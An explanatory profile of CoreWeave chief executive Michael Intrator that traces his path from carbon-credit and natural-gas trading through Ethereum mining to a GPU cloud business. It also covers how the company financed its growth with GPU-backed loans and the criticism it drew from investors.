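# Michael Intrator's career from commodities trading to chief executive of CoreWeave

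## What did Michael Intrator do before CoreWeave?

Michael Intrator is a co-founder, the chairman and the chief executive of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power to businesses that build and run artificial intelligence (AI). It mainly rents out time on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once and are widely used to render images and run AI. CoreWeave says in *Mike Intrator*, a biography on its website, that nine of the ten leading developers of foundation models use its services. Foundation models are the large general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots.

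Intrator worked in emissions and natural-gas investing for nearly two decades before CoreWeave's founding in 2017, first at the asset manager Natsource and then at Hudson Ridge, a hedge fund business he co-founded. A hedge fund is a private investment fund, usually for wealthy people and institutions, that can bet on falling as well as rising prices.

### Education

Michael Intrator holds a B.A. in political science from Binghamton University and a master's in public administration from Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA), according to CoreWeave's proxy statement, *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026). He focused on environmental policy at Columbia, according to London Tech Week's conference biography, *Michael Intrator*. Columbia Business School identifies him as "SIPA '95", which dates his master's to 1995. The career history in the proxy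 statement begins in September 1998, so it doesn't cover the three years after Columbia.

### Natsource and the carbon trade

Intrator worked at Natsource Asset Management from September 1998 to July 2014. Natsource's business depended on pollution rules. According to *Jack Cogen*, TIGER 21's profile of its founder, the firm began by structuring energy commodity deals and grew into one of the largest private managers of greenhouse-gas assets.

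Part of Natsource's trade was in emissions allowances. In the American programme for sulphur dioxide, regulators set a national limit on what fossil-fuel power plants could emit each year and issued tradable allowances to match. Owners had to surrender one allowance for every ton they emitted, as *Ex Post Evaluation*, a study of the programme, explains. Plants that could cut emissions cheaply could sell their spare allowances to plants that couldn't. TIGER 21's profile of a Natsource managing director, *David Oppenheimer*, lists sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxide allowances among his work, along with renewable energy certificates.

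Natsource made its name in project-based carbon credits. Unlike allowances, which are shares of a fixed total, these credits are created only if a project runs and its owners can show that emissions fell below what they would otherwise have been. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, set targets for industrialised countries but let them meet part of those targets by paying for cuts in developing countries through the Clean Development Mechanism. A project there that destroys or avoids greenhouse gas earns one credit, called a "certified emission reduction", for each tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. Such projects had generated almost 430 million credits by 2010, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group (EIA, 2010).

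Funds bought these credits before they existed. In a typical deal, a fund agreed to buy the credits that a developer's project, such as one at a chemical plant in China, was expected to earn over several years. The price was below what the fund expected to get for them later. The fund might pay some of the money early because the developer needed it to build. The scheme's executive board had to approve the project. The fund then received the credits in batches and passed them to clients who needed them or sold them on the market. Buying from many projects spread the risk that any one of them would fall short.

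In an example with invented numbers, a fund agrees to buy 1,000,000 credits at €8 each, payable on delivery, and to sell 900,000 of them to a power company at €12. It keeps the rest in case of a shortfall. If all the credits arrive and the spare ones also sell for €12, the fund pays €8 million, takes in €12 million and earns €4 million. If the plant delivers only 700,000, the fund has to buy 200,000 on the open market to supply the power company. At a market price of €20 its profit falls to €1.2 million, and above €26 it loses money. If the fund had not agreed to sell any credits in advance and the market price fell to €5, it would lose €3 million on a full delivery. If regulators stopped accepting that type of credit, any the fund still held could become worthless.

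Natsource ran this business for two kinds of clients. Companies that needed credits to meet their own limits joined its Greenhouse Gas Credit Aggregation Pool, a "buyers' pool" that combined the purchasing power of 26 participants. Energy Risk's *Natsource closes pool* puts total commitments at €455 million, while the trade publication Hedgeweek reports €510 million from the same number of participants. Investors seeking a profit could buy into the Aeolus funds, which took positions in emissions and renewable-energy markets and helped finance developers.

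According to Opalesque's *Carbon hedge fund bounces back in August, +22.24% YTD* (2008), Intrator managed the Aeolus funds with Benjamin Richardson and Jack Cogen, Natsource's founder. The offshore version of Aeolus II gained 22.24% in the first eight months of 2008, and the onshore version gained 17.97%. Both rose by about 4% in August, when energy commodities were falling, which Natsource attributed to their holdings of project credits. These figures end two weeks before Lehman Brothers collapsed, so they don't cover the funds' performance during the crisis.

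According to CoreWeave's filings, Intrator held "roles of increasing responsibilities" at Natsource, rising to principal portfolio manager, and oversaw investments in global environmental markets and related energy products. The filings don't give the date of the promotion. According to Intrator's London Tech Week conference biography, Natsource and its subsidiaries had over $1.2 billion in assets and commitments at the peak, and Intrator led the team that "structured and syndicated" some of the world's largest project-based carbon transactions.

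The first of these claims holds up and may even be an understatement. Opalesque reported that Natsource had about $1.4 billion under management in September 2008. The founder's profile gives a figure of over $1.1 billion. The profile is undated, but it calls Cogen the current chairman of the International Emissions Trading Association, a post he held from January 2008 to January 2011. Brodach's 2009 conference presentation, *Carbon Funds*, put the carbon-fund industry at $12.87 billion in August 2008. If that total and Opalesque's figure cover the same things, Natsource managed about a ninth of the industry's money.

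An official record describes a deal that fits the second claim. In August 2006 the World Bank completed the first tranche of its Umbrella Carbon Facility, a €799 million ($1.02 billion) purchase of credits from two chemical companies in Jiangsu province. The World Bank's *Umbrella Carbon Facility Completes Allocation of First Tranche* (2006) calls it "the largest carbon finance deal ever". Two Natsource entities, Canadenis and Tamarisk, were among the private buyers. Hedgeweek reported that they would take about 23 million credits between them, 24.5% of those offered to the private sector. EIA later put the facility's purchase at almost 130 million credits for €775 million, or roughly €6 each. At that price, Natsource's share would have cost about €137 million.

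The World Bank's announcement and Hedgeweek's report both quote Cogen and don't mention Intrator or anyone else from Natsource. The best evidence of Intrator's personal role is the founder's profile, which says Cogen worked "in partnership with Michael Intrator" on trading strategy and on finding, structuring and executing credit purchases for the fund. Intrator therefore very probably had a senior role in deals of this kind, but only the conference biography says he led the team on the largest ones.

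The same deal shows how exposed the business was to regulators. The two plants made a refrigerant, and the process gave off HFC-23, a waste gas with 11,700 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. Burning one tonne of it therefore earned more than 11,000 credits, which gave plants an obvious financial reason to produce more. By 2010 campaigners were attacking the whole class of projects. Eco-Business' *W.Bank defends controversial HFC carbon-cut plants* quotes Eva Filzmoser of the pressure group CDM Watch, who accused some operators of "gaming the system". The World Bank defended the plants, including the two Chinese ones.

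In the 2009 presentation, Brodach listed the troubles facing carbon funds as scarce cash after the financial crisis, uncertain regulation and the short time left before the Kyoto phase ended. Natsource's buyers' pool covered obligations only up to 2012. That year the agribusiness company Bunge bought Climate Change Capital, another buyer in the World Bank deal, for $9 million. Three years later, Carbon Pulse reported that Bunge had decided to close it. Intrator left Natsource in July 2014 and Cogen that December. The state of the carbon market is a plausible reason, but CoreWeave gives none for either departure.

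### Hudson Ridge

By then Intrator had been running another firm, Hudson Ridge Asset Management, for a year and a half. He co-founded it in January 2013 and was its chief executive until January 2018. The firm traded American natural gas, and its strategy was "100% fundamental, 100% systematic", according to *Hudson Ridge Asset Management*, a profile by the investment fund data company Preqin.

"Fundamental" means that the trader bases trades on physical supply and demand. Gas output changes fairly slowly, while demand varies sharply with the weather because gas is used for heating in winter and to generate power for air conditioning in summer. Underground storage absorbs the difference. A fundamental model estimates production, uses weather forecasts to estimate demand, and calculates how much gas will be left in storage weeks or months ahead. If that amount is less than other traders seem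 to expect, today's price for future delivery is probably too low. "Systematic" means that written rules determine whether to buy or sell, how much, and when to get out, and the manager doesn't override them on a hunch. Hudson Ridge did not publish its own model, so this describes only the general method. Weather matters enough in this trade that a Houston gas fund preparing to launch in 2015 had a meteorologist as its portfolio manager (Gravrand, 2015, *New CTA aims to seize the natural gas opportunity*).

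Gas is risky to trade even with rules in place. According to the trade-press article *Natural gas market tempts hedge funds*, the main US benchmark price rose from around $2 per million British thermal units to $10 in the winter of 2000–01, and the hedge fund Amaranth Advisors collapsed in 2006 after losing more than $6 billion on gas. By the time of the article, the problem was low prices instead. Hydraulic fracturing, a technique for freeing gas from shale rock, had arrived, and some hedge funds had pulled back.

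Hudson Ridge was a small firm in that market. Its one known fund dates from 2014 and took its first outside money on February 1, 2015, two years after the firm began. Intrator signed a notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), dated February 24, 2017, as president and chief executive of the investment manager. In that notice, Hudson Ridge Fund (2017) reported that it had raised $31,305,000 from 24 investors, an average of about $1.3 million each. Natsource at its height had managed about 45 times that total. The Hudson Ridge fund's value on the date of the notice could have been higher or lower than the amount raised, depending on gains, losses and withdrawals, and the fund declined to disclose its size on the form.

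No public filing appears to give the fund's returns or the assets it managed, and the firm appears to have made no public filings as an investment adviser or with the US commodity regulator, so outsiders cannot tell whether the strategy made money for its investors. Preqin's profile records that the firm closed and liquidated the fund in the third quarter of 2018, but does not give a reason. The profile also describes a "repeatable investment process", which reads like marketing copy and is not evidence of performance.

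### Overlapping jobs and familiar colleagues

The dates in CoreWeave's proxy statement and its March 2025 offering document, the *Prospectus*, don't fit the neat sequence in which short biographies of Intrator list the three firms. The two documents also show that two other people made much the same career moves.

| | Natsource | Hudson Ridge | CoreWeave, from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Intrator | Sept 1998 – July 2014 | Jan 2013 – Jan 2018 (co-founder, chief executive) | Sept 2017 |
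| Brian Venturo | May 2007 – Dec 2012 | Jan 2013 – Jan 2018 (partner) | Oct 2017 |
| Jack Cogen | Sept 1994 – Dec 2014 (founder, chief executive) | Nov 2013 – June 2018 (director) | Sept 2017 |

Intrator held posts at both Natsource and Hudson Ridge for eighteen months, and he led both Hudson Ridge and CoreWeave for about four months, from late 2017 to early 2018. The filings don't show how he divided his time. The first overlap, at least, seems to have been amicable, because Cogen joined Hudson Ridge's board ten months after Intrator started the firm, while still chief executive of Natsource.

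Brian Venturo, who later co-founded CoreWeave with Intrator and others, has an economics degree from Haverford College. He joined Natsource in 2007, in his early twenties, and became portfolio manager for energy and emissions, trading the firm's own portfolio. He left in December 2012 and was a partner at Hudson Ridge the next month. By the time CoreWeave began, he and Intrator had worked together for ten years, at two firms and in two quite different markets.

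Cogen was the senior figure of the three, about twelve years older than Intrator. He spent the 1980s at Chase Manhattan Bank, where he became global risk manager for commodities, and then moved to the brokerage Euro Brokers. There, according to TIGER 21, he built the first desk for brokering natural-gas swaps, private contracts in which one side pays a fixed price for gas and the other pays the market price. He founded Natsource in 1994. Because Cogen, who headed Natsource, had a background in gas, and Intrator's and Venturo's job descriptions there both included "related energy products", moving from carbon trading to a gas fund was a smaller change than it seems. Cogen stayed on Hudson Ridge's board until June 2018, five months after Intrator and Venturo had left. By then he had been a director of CoreWeave for nine months.

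## How did a natural-gas trader come to run a computing company?

Intrator was still running Hudson Ridge when he and Brian Venturo bought their first GPU in 2016. They used it to mine on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, and within a year the sideline had outgrown their office. The company they formed in September 2017 at first made most of its money from mining. It began renting its GPUs to other businesses around 2019 and had stopped mining by the end of 2022.

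### A GPU on a pool table

Intrator wrote in a 2021 post on the company's blog that the first GPU sat on a pool table "in a lower Manhattan office overlooking the East River", as quoted in Runtime's *How CoreWeave went all-in on Nvidia to take on Big Cloud*. More GPUs soon covered the table, according to NBC New York's *Nvidia turned CoreWeave into a major player in AI* (2025).

Venturo has attributed the purchase to a commodity trader's curiosity. In All Global News' *CoreWeave IPO*, a reposted interview, he says the partners wanted to know how cryptocurrency was made before putting money into it. According to the same account, they also turned to cryptocurrency because the end of Hudson Ridge had left them with free time. That doesn't fit the dates, since the first GPU arrived in 2016 and both men stayed at Hudson Ridge until January 2018.

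The founders chose Ethereum over Bitcoin because of the hardware. Serious Bitcoin miners use chips that can only mine Bitcoin, while anyone with a good graphics card (GPU) could mine Ethereum. According to TBPN Digest's *CoreWeave co-founder Brian Venturo on GPU cloud infrastructure* (2025), the founders thought GPUs let miners compete on equal terms and could be put to other uses. In 2018 they learned that a big producer of Bitcoin chips had been quietly running with 30% better power efficiency, which would have put an ordinary Bitcoin miner at a serious disadvantage.

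One weekend in August 2017, with the air conditioning off, dozens of GPUs heated the sixth-floor office to 130°F (54°C), and Intrator feared the building might catch fire. "I flipped," he told Shrivastava and Liu (2025), who tell the story in *The Great Compute Crapshoot*. The founders disconnected servers almost too hot to touch, loaded them into a pickup truck and drove to New Jersey, where a garage belonging to Venturo's grandfather became their first data centre.

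According to CoreWeave's prospectus, they formed the company a month later, in September 2017, as The Atlantic Crypto Corporation LLC. It became a corporation a year later.

### How mining earned money

Ethereum is a ledger of transactions kept jointly by thousands of computers, and its currency is ether. Until September 2022, miners competed to add each new batch of transactions, or "block". A miner's computer combined the block with a trial number and ran the result through a formula with an unpredictable output. If the output fell below a set target, the miner won newly created ether and the users' fees. Otherwise the computer tried another number. GPUs are good at this because they can try many numbers at once.

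The network adjusted the difficulty of mining so that blocks appeared at a fairly steady rate however many miners took part. The total daily payout in ether was therefore roughly fixed, and each miner could expect a share proportional to their computing power. A miner's daily profit was that share of the payout, multiplied by the price of ether, minus the cost of electricity and space.

Suppose a miner owns 1,000 GPUs that cost $400 each. (These numbers are illustrative.) Each card earns 0.005 ether a day and costs $1 a day to run and house. With ether at $400, a card brings in $2 a day, $1 of it profit, so the fleet makes a profit of $1,000 a day and pays for itself in 400 days. With ether at $200, the miner only covers the daily costs. At $100, a card brings in 50 cents a day, and the fleet loses $500 a day.

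At that point a machine that can only mine is worth very little, but a GPU can still render images for a film studio. If studios rent each card for 15 hours a day at 10 cents an hour, each card brings in $1.50 a day and the fleet makes $500, even though ether is still at $100.

A slump also creates bargains. Miners with high costs switch off, which leaves a larger share of the rewards for everyone else. If half the network's computing power disappears, each remaining card earns 0.01 ether a day and breaks even with ether at $100. Miners who go bust have to sell their equipment. Someone who buys their $400 cards for $80 each recovers the money in 80 days once a card is making $1 a day again.

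### The crash of 2018

Ether lost more than 90% of its value between January and December 2018, and Atlantic Crypto bought hardware while others were selling. Intrator wrote in his 2021 post that the company grew from hundreds of GPUs to tens of thousands through "strategic acquisitions of distressed hardware" in the winter of 2018–19, and that it came to run seven sites.

By the end of 2020 the company was the largest GPU miner in North America, with 50,000 GPUs, according to the notes to Castle Island Ventures' podcast episode *Brian Venturo (CoreWeave) on the journey from mining crypto to the cloud*. It had bought some of the GPUs cheaply from insolvent mining farms. According to the notes, Venturo priced hardware with a model based on options, contracts that let the holder profit from a price rise while risking only what the contract cost. A cheap GPU is similar because its owner can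 mine when the price of ether is high and switch off when it's low, so most of the risk is in the purchase price. His model is probably the clearest example of the founders' trading background shaping the new business.

Venturo still described it as a contrarian bet on a "binary outcome", in which cryptocurrency would either go to zero or not, in a 2021 Odd Lots podcast interview whose transcript BloombergQuint published. The company could easily have ended up with a garage full of second-hand graphics cards.

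### Who did what

Intrator was chief executive from the start. In the early days he also helped employees set up GPU servers, a former engineer, John Lynch, told NBC New York. He pushed for faster buying, too. During the chip shortage of 2021, Venturo found about 250 scarce processors in stock and bought 100 of them. Intrator told him to go back and get the rest, since Venturo complained about shortages every day, but fifteen minutes had passed and the remaining processors were gone.

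Venturo was chief technology officer from October 2017 to March 2024, when he became chief strategy officer, according to the R&D Council of New Jersey. He said in 2021 that about half his job was scouring the internet for parts.

Brannin McBee, the third founder, came from a different trading firm, Windy Bay Power. All Global News reports that the others met him through a data company he had founded, which Hudson Ridge used. McBee was chief strategy officer until March 2024 and then became chief development officer.

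Peter Salanki, who joined in June 2019, is sometimes also called a co-founder, but CoreWeave's prospectus defines "Co-Founders" as only Intrator, Venturo and McBee.

### From mining to renting

In Briefly's *CoreWeave's CEO says being 'nerdy' helped it pivot from crypto*, Intrator says the company came through the slump in good shape and immediately began looking for other uses for its chips. Its first product outside cryptocurrency was a rendering service for users of Blender, a free 3D graphics program. The service launched in 2018 or 2019 and drew about 1,000 sign-ups on its first day, according to TBPN Digest.

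Other work came through acquaintances. Venturo told Runtime that one of them, who knew the founders had a lot of computing power, had a friend who needed to run an AI model for a text adventure game. The founders found that customers like this had trouble getting large numbers of GPUs at short notice from big cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. In December 2019 they renamed the company CoreWeave, dropping "Crypto" from its name.

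CoreWeave's early customers included visual effects studios. Andrew Bly, who ran the New York studio Molecule VFX, told NBC New York that rendering was faster than it had been on Amazon's service, but that some of his West Coast employees had problems because CoreWeave had no data centre there. CoreWeave's managers asked for less than a month to fix this. Bly assumed it was impossible, but they had equipment running in Nevada in time. CoreWeave's advertising also claimed that its prices were 80% below those of traditional cloud providers.

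Mining made this kind of service affordable to run. A studio might want thousands of GPUs for six hours and then none for three weeks, so CoreWeave needed far more than its customers used on a normal day. Venturo gave BloombergQuint the example of a cluster of 20,000 GPUs with steady demand for 3,000. The other 17,000 could mine, earning about 60% of what customers would pay for them. On those figures, the cluster would earn as much as 13,200 rented GPUs, more than four times the revenue from the 3,000 alone.

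### The early money

Mining income also let the founders put off selling large stakes to investors. Venturo estimated in 2021 that the company had raised only "6 or 7 million bucks" in total, some of it from the founders and their partners. He said that founders didn't want to give up shares to buy equipment that loses value.

Contrary Research records a seed round of $1.2 million in February 2019. Private investors lent a further $4 million through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The notes carried 7% annual interest, which was added to the debt instead of being paid in cash.

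The notes were converted into shares in April 2023. Intrator, who had therefore been a lender to his own company as well as its chief executive, received about $585,000 of stock. Jack Cogen, the former head of Natsource, received the same amount through affiliated entities, as did Stephen Jamison, a director until that month, through a company he helped manage. The three received 35% of the shares issued for the notes, so all those shares were worth about $5 million at the price they paid. If interest explains the whole difference from the original $4 million, the lenders put up the money around 2019 or 2020, though this is a rough estimate because the $4 million is rounded. At the $40 share price of the 2025 listing, each man's block would have been worth $58 million.

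CoreWeave raised its first large sum from outside investors in October 2021, when funds run by the investment firm Magnetar bought $50 million of convertible notes. That was at least seven times the total Venturo said the company had raised before. Magnetar later became one of its main backers.

### The end of mining

Ethereum's developers had long planned to replace mining with "proof of stake", in which people who put up ether as a deposit take turns adding blocks. The change would make mining machines useless on the network. Venturo told BloombergQuint in 2021 that he expected it to happen eventually, but thought it "a little bit crazy" to believe that GPU mining would die. He pointed out that after Bitcoin miners moved to specialised chips, GPU owners soon had a new currency to mine.

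The switch, known as the Merge, came in September 2022. CoreWeave closed its mining unit that month, so Venturo's forecast was of little use to his own company. Without the mining income that had paid for its idle chips, CoreWeave had to find customers for them.

The old mining fleet probably helped less with this than the simple example above suggests. CoreWeave was an official Nvidia cloud partner, and Venturo said in 2021 that the partnership barred it from renting out consumer graphics cards, so it had to buy Nvidia's data-centre models for its customers. At the end of 2022 CoreWeave had a little over 17,000 GPUs in three data centres, about a third of the number Castle Island Ventures had reported two years earlier. The most likely explanation is that it had sold or retired most of its mining cards, or left them out of the count.

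CoreWeave was still small in 2022, with revenue of $16 million and a net loss of $31 million, but that year it made a large purchase of H100s, Nvidia's new data-centre chip for AI. Magnetar supplied another $125 million in October. The size of the H100 order is uncertain, but by June 2023 CoreWeave had a cluster of the chips that finished a standard AI training test in eleven minutes, a record at the time.

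CoreWeave depended on Nvidia for the chips. One Friday evening in late 2022, Intrator and Venturo got 15 minutes' notice of a video call in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would question them. Albergotti (2025), in *Despite CoreWeave’s relentless pursuit of compute, questions remain about AI*, describes it as a conversation that could make or break the company. Runtime credits the Nvidia partnership with giving CoreWeave access to GPUs just as the cryptocurrency boom was fading.

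### How early did Intrator see AI coming?

In its citation for an award to Intrator, the accounting firm EY says he understood the potential of generative AI in 2017. This kind of AI produces text, images and other material, and OpenAI's ChatGPT made it famous in late 2022.

The founders' own accounts make this hard to believe. Venturo told Wired in May 2024 that the GPU purchases began as a joke. Intrator has said that the company spent its first three years mining. He also admitted that the founders had "no idea" what the market would become (Goldman, 2024, *An AI company you never heard of just raised $1 billion*). Atlantic Crypto also seems an odd company name for someone who expected an AI boom to choose.

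A weaker version of the claim holds up better. If Venturo's later account is right, the founders chose chips with other uses, and that choice kept the company alive when mining ended. But they turned first to rendering, and equipment with several uses is a sensible choice when you don't know which use will make money.

Clear signs of interest in generative AI appear about three years after the date in the citation. The podcast notes from December 2020 mention a plan to train an open-source version of GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI had released that year. Even in 2021, Venturo mentioned visual effects before AI when he described the business to BloombergQuint.

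By October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the emphasis had shifted toward image-generating AI. Venturo and McBee spent much of another podcast, Castle Island Ventures' *Brian Venturo and Brannin McBee (CoreWeave) on Building an Industrial Scale GPU*, on that subject and the rapid growth of Stable Diffusion, an image model released that summer.

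## How did Intrator finance CoreWeave's growth?

CoreWeave's revenue rose more than a hundredfold in two years, from $16 million in 2022 to $229 million in 2023 and $1.9 billion in 2024. Its net losses also grew, from $31 million to $594 million and then $863 million. Over the same period, the company went from about 17,000 GPUs in three data centres to more than 250,000 in 32, according to its prospectus.

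The few million dollars the founders had raised in the mining years could not pay for CoreWeave's growth. In 2024 the company spent $8.7 billion in cash on investments, mainly equipment. Its operations brought in $2.7 billion, helped by customers who paid in advance. It borrowed most of the rest, using its chips and customer contracts as security.

### How a GPU-backed loan works

The loans depend on take-or-pay contracts. A customer reserves GPUs for two to five years at a fixed hourly price and pays for a minimum amount whether or not it uses them. A lender can value four years of promised payments from a large company much more easily than a film studio's occasional rentals. Such contracts supplied 20% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2022 and 96% in 2024.

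CoreWeave describes a process that usually runs as follows:

1. A customer signs a contract and pays part of the price in advance. At the end of 2024 these prepayments averaged 15% to 25% of the contracts' total value.
2. CoreWeave orders the chips at about the same time. One of its subsidiaries borrows part of the cost from lenders who have already agreed to a maximum sum, and draws the money in stages.
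3. The lenders take the subsidiary's chips, its rights to the customer's payments and its shares as security.
4. CoreWeave installs the equipment, which takes about three months, and starts sending monthly bills.
5. The customer's payments cover the interest and the quarterly repayments. CoreWeave can use what is left over.

A CoreWeave subsidiary signed the first big loan of this kind, for up to $2.3 billion, on July 30, 2023. Magnetar and the investment firm Blackstone led the lenders. The interest rate was 9.62 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for the cost of borrowing dollars overnight, and averaged 14.11% at the end of 2024. By then the subsidiary had repaid $288 million of the loan and paid $255 million in interest. The rest is due by March 2028.

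The second loan, in May 2024, was for up to $7.6 billion, and its interest rate depended on the customer's credit rating. CoreWeave paid 6 to 6.5 percentage points above SOFR if rating agencies considered the customer a safe borrower ("investment grade"). For any other customer it paid 13 points above SOFR, which added at least $6.5 million a year in interest for every $100 million borrowed. The average rate at the end of 2024 was 10.53%. The lenders also limited customers without an investment-grade rating to 35% of the expected payments. From January 2026, they required total expected payments to be at least 1.4 times what the subsidiary owed in interest and repayments.

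CoreWeave guaranteed both loans. If a subsidiary runs short, the lenders can turn to the parent company for the money.

### What happens if the customer stops paying

Suppose a set of chips costs $100 million. (The numbers are invented and leave out the prepayment.) The subsidiary borrows $80 million at 10% interest, and CoreWeave puts in the other $20 million. The customer agrees to pay $50 million a year for four years. Running the equipment costs $10 million of that, which leaves $40 million a year.

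The subsidiary repays $20 million of the loan each year. Including interest, it pays the lenders $28 million in the first year, then $26 million, $24 million and $22 million. CoreWeave collects a surplus of $60 million over the four years, which leaves $40 million after it recovers its own $20 million. It also owns the four-year-old chips debt-free.

Now suppose the customer goes bankrupt after a year, when the subsidiary still owes $60 million. CoreWeave finds another customer, but at 60% of the old price. That brings in $20 million a year after running costs, but the lenders are due $26 million the next year. CoreWeave has to cover the $6 million shortfall, then shortfalls of $4 million and $2 million in the following two years, and its total loss is $20 million. If instead nobody wants to rent the chips and they sell second-hand for only $35 million, CoreWeave owes the remaining $25 million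 of the loan under its guarantee, and its total loss is $33 million.

A fall in the value of the chips does less harm by itself, because as long as the customer pays, the subsidiary can repay the loan even if the chips have become almost worthless. The two loan agreements limit the debt according to the value of the equipment, but they define that value as what CoreWeave paid minus depreciation, so a drop in second-hand prices doesn't directly trigger a repayment.

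The subsidiary could struggle to repay its debt if the customer's contract ends first. If the customer in the example had signed for three years, the subsidiary would still owe $20 million when the contract ended. If rents had halved by then, the chips would earn $15 million after costs in the fourth year, but $22 million would be due. The real agreements reduce this danger by also tying the size of the loan to the payments still under contract, which forces faster repayment when a contract is short. They offer little protection against a slump in AI, which would cut the value of the chips and push customers into default at the same time.

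### Share sales and Magnetar's terms

CoreWeave sold shares to investors twice in this period, and Magnetar took part in both sales as well as both loans.

| Date | Type of funding | Amount | Price or average interest | Magnetar's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 – January 2024 | Series B shares | about $446 million | $5.58 a share | bought $336 million |
| July 2023 | GPU-backed loan | up to $2.3 billion | 14.11% | a lead lender |
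| May 2024 | Series C shares | about $1.2 billion | $38.96 a share | bought $350 million |
| May 2024 | GPU-backed loan | up to $7.6 billion | 10.53% | co-lead investor |

Magnetar bought three-quarters of the first share issue. A year later, new investors were paying seven times as much per share.

The second share issue was partly like a loan, because most or all of its buyers gained the right to sell their shares back to CoreWeave at about the price they had paid. Buying them back could have cost the company $1.2 billion in cash. They could use this right two years after the listing or in August 2029, whichever came first. CoreWeave reported in its results that the right ended early, in the third quarter of 2025, because the share price had risen far enough.

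Magnetar's earlier money turned out to be expensive for the founders and other shareholders. The $50 million of notes it bought in 2021 became 24.5 million shares, worth $982 million at the $40 listing price. CoreWeave repaid the $125 million it had borrowed in October 2022 with $136 million in cash, but the lenders had also received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. The price was a twentieth of a cent each for 7.8 million of those shares, so those warrants alone were worth about $312 million at the listing price. CoreWeave was still small when it made that deal and probably had little bargaining power.

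CoreWeave also invested with Magnetar, putting $50 million in 2024 into a fund that was buying shares in a private company. Another Magnetar fund paid CoreWeave a refundable deposit of about $230 million to reserve computing time for start-ups the fund backed. Magnetar's chief operating officer, Ernie Rogers, sat on CoreWeave's board for a time.

By the end of 2024, CoreWeave had arranged about $12.9 billion of debt. The two GPU-backed loans made up $9.9 billion of this. The rest was a $1 billion term loan, a $650 million credit line and $1.3 billion of financing from an equipment maker. CoreWeave had not drawn all of it, and owed roughly $8 billion.

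### How much was due to Intrator's trading background?

Intrator says trading chiefly taught him to manage risk and structure contracts. The way CoreWeave buys its chips supports this. The company limits its risk by waiting for a signed contract before it orders equipment, much as a carbon fund does by selling its credits in advance. CoreWeave also says its team has long experience of hedging power costs, a natural skill for former gas traders.

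Lenders had been financing power stations and pipelines against long-term customer contracts for decades. Financing chips this way was new, and lenders had to be willing to try it even though chips lose value much faster than pipelines. Magnetar already knew the company and had good reason to want it to grow.

Nvidia mattered at least as much. CoreWeave was among the first cloud companies to offer Nvidia's H100, and the first to make a later system, the GB200, generally available. Nvidia held 17.9 million CoreWeave shares, worth $717 million at the listing price. It was also a customer, and had paid CoreWeave about $320 million by the end of 2024 under a contract signed in April 2023. *CoreWeave’s Staggering Fall From Market Grace Highlights AI Bubble Fears* puts Nvidia's stake after the listing at 7%. Under a $6.3 billion agreement announced in September 2025, Nvidia also gained access to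 computing capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to anyone else.

Microsoft was CoreWeave's largest customer in both 2023 and 2024. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft and Google used CoreWeave only because Nvidia wasn't supplying them with enough chips and CoreWeave could build quickly. If Luria is right, CoreWeave was lucky to have chips during a shortage. It still needed financing in place to take advantage of that, and Intrator's background probably helped most in arranging it.

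### Dependence on Microsoft

Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, or nearly $1.2 billion. Luria expected Microsoft to stop needing CoreWeave before their contracts ran out. The contracts are take-or-pay, so Microsoft has to pay for the capacity it reserved even if it doesn't use it, but it doesn't have to renew them.

In the prospectus, CoreWeave answered this concern by pointing to a new contract with OpenAI worth up to $11.55 billion. Added to the $15.1 billion of work already under contract at the end of 2024, it brought Microsoft's share of expected future revenue below half. CoreWeave now depended less on one company, but OpenAI was a riskier debtor than Microsoft. In the same Fortune article, a sceptic asks why CoreWeave was paying 10% to 15% on its debt if its clients, "other than OpenAI", had the highest credit ratings.

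CoreWeave paid a high margin on its 2023 loan partly because the lenders were taking a risk on the chips and on a young company. Lenders have since become less worried about both. In 2025 CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan at 4 percentage points above SOFR, less than half the margin on the 2023 loan.

### The broken loan terms

CoreWeave broke some of the terms of its borrowing in 2024, and its lenders waived the breaches. A breach can be serious even if no payment is missed, because both GPU-backed loans require early repayment after an event of default. Both also contain cross-default clauses, under which a default on certain other debts counts as a default on the loan itself, so several large loans could fall due together.

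The lenders' later decisions suggest that the breaches didn't alarm them. In 2025 CoreWeave and its lenders amended the $7.6 billion loan to create a new $3 billion portion at 4.25 percentage points above SOFR, well below the original cost. CoreWeave had also agreed to hold about $500 million from its listing in a restricted account as security for that loan, though it is unclear whether this was related to the breaches.

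### How long the chips last

The argument about depreciation is harder to settle. Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over its expected useful life. A $100 million set of chips adds $25 million a year to expenses if the company expects it to last four years, but only about $14 million if it expects seven, so assuming a longer life makes the same business look more profitable.

In October 2025, CNBC asked Intrator about his equipment becoming obsolete, and he said customers were willing to rent the GPUs for "6 or 7 years". Benzinga's *Short Seller Jim Chanos Warns CoreWeave's GPU Economics Could Mean 0% Return* (2025) reports the response from Chanos, an investor known for betting against companies. According to Stocktwits, Chanos spread the $19.1 billion of capital CoreWeave was using over seven years, the top of Intrator's range, and calculated a return of 0%. By his figures, the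 resulting cost of about $2.7 billion a year used up everything the business earned.

Intrator offered some evidence that November, when he told analysts that a customer whose contract for H100 clusters had expired renewed at within 5% of the original price. That is a good sign for chips about three years old, but computing power was scarce at the time, and the renewal can't show what the chips will earn in their sixth year. Gerut (2026), in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*, reported that he was still describing near-term capacity as "effectively sold out" in August 2026.

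Chanos replied that CoreWeave's margins were shrinking despite the renewals, and he has been right about this so far. The company's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay, was 16% in the third quarter of 2025. Its forecast for 2026 implies about 10%. Some of the fall is probably due to new data centres, which cost money before they bring in revenue.

### Kerrisdale's attack

On September 15, 2025, the investment firm Kerrisdale Capital published a report calling CoreWeave "a debt fueled GPU rental business with no moat", according to Benzinga's *Nvidia Deal Sends CoreWeave Stock Higher*. By "no moat", Kerrisdale meant that competitors could easily copy the business. Kerrisdale disclosed that it had bet against the shares, so it stood to profit if the report persuaded investors to sell. CoreWeave had not responded to Benzinga's request for comment when the article appeared.

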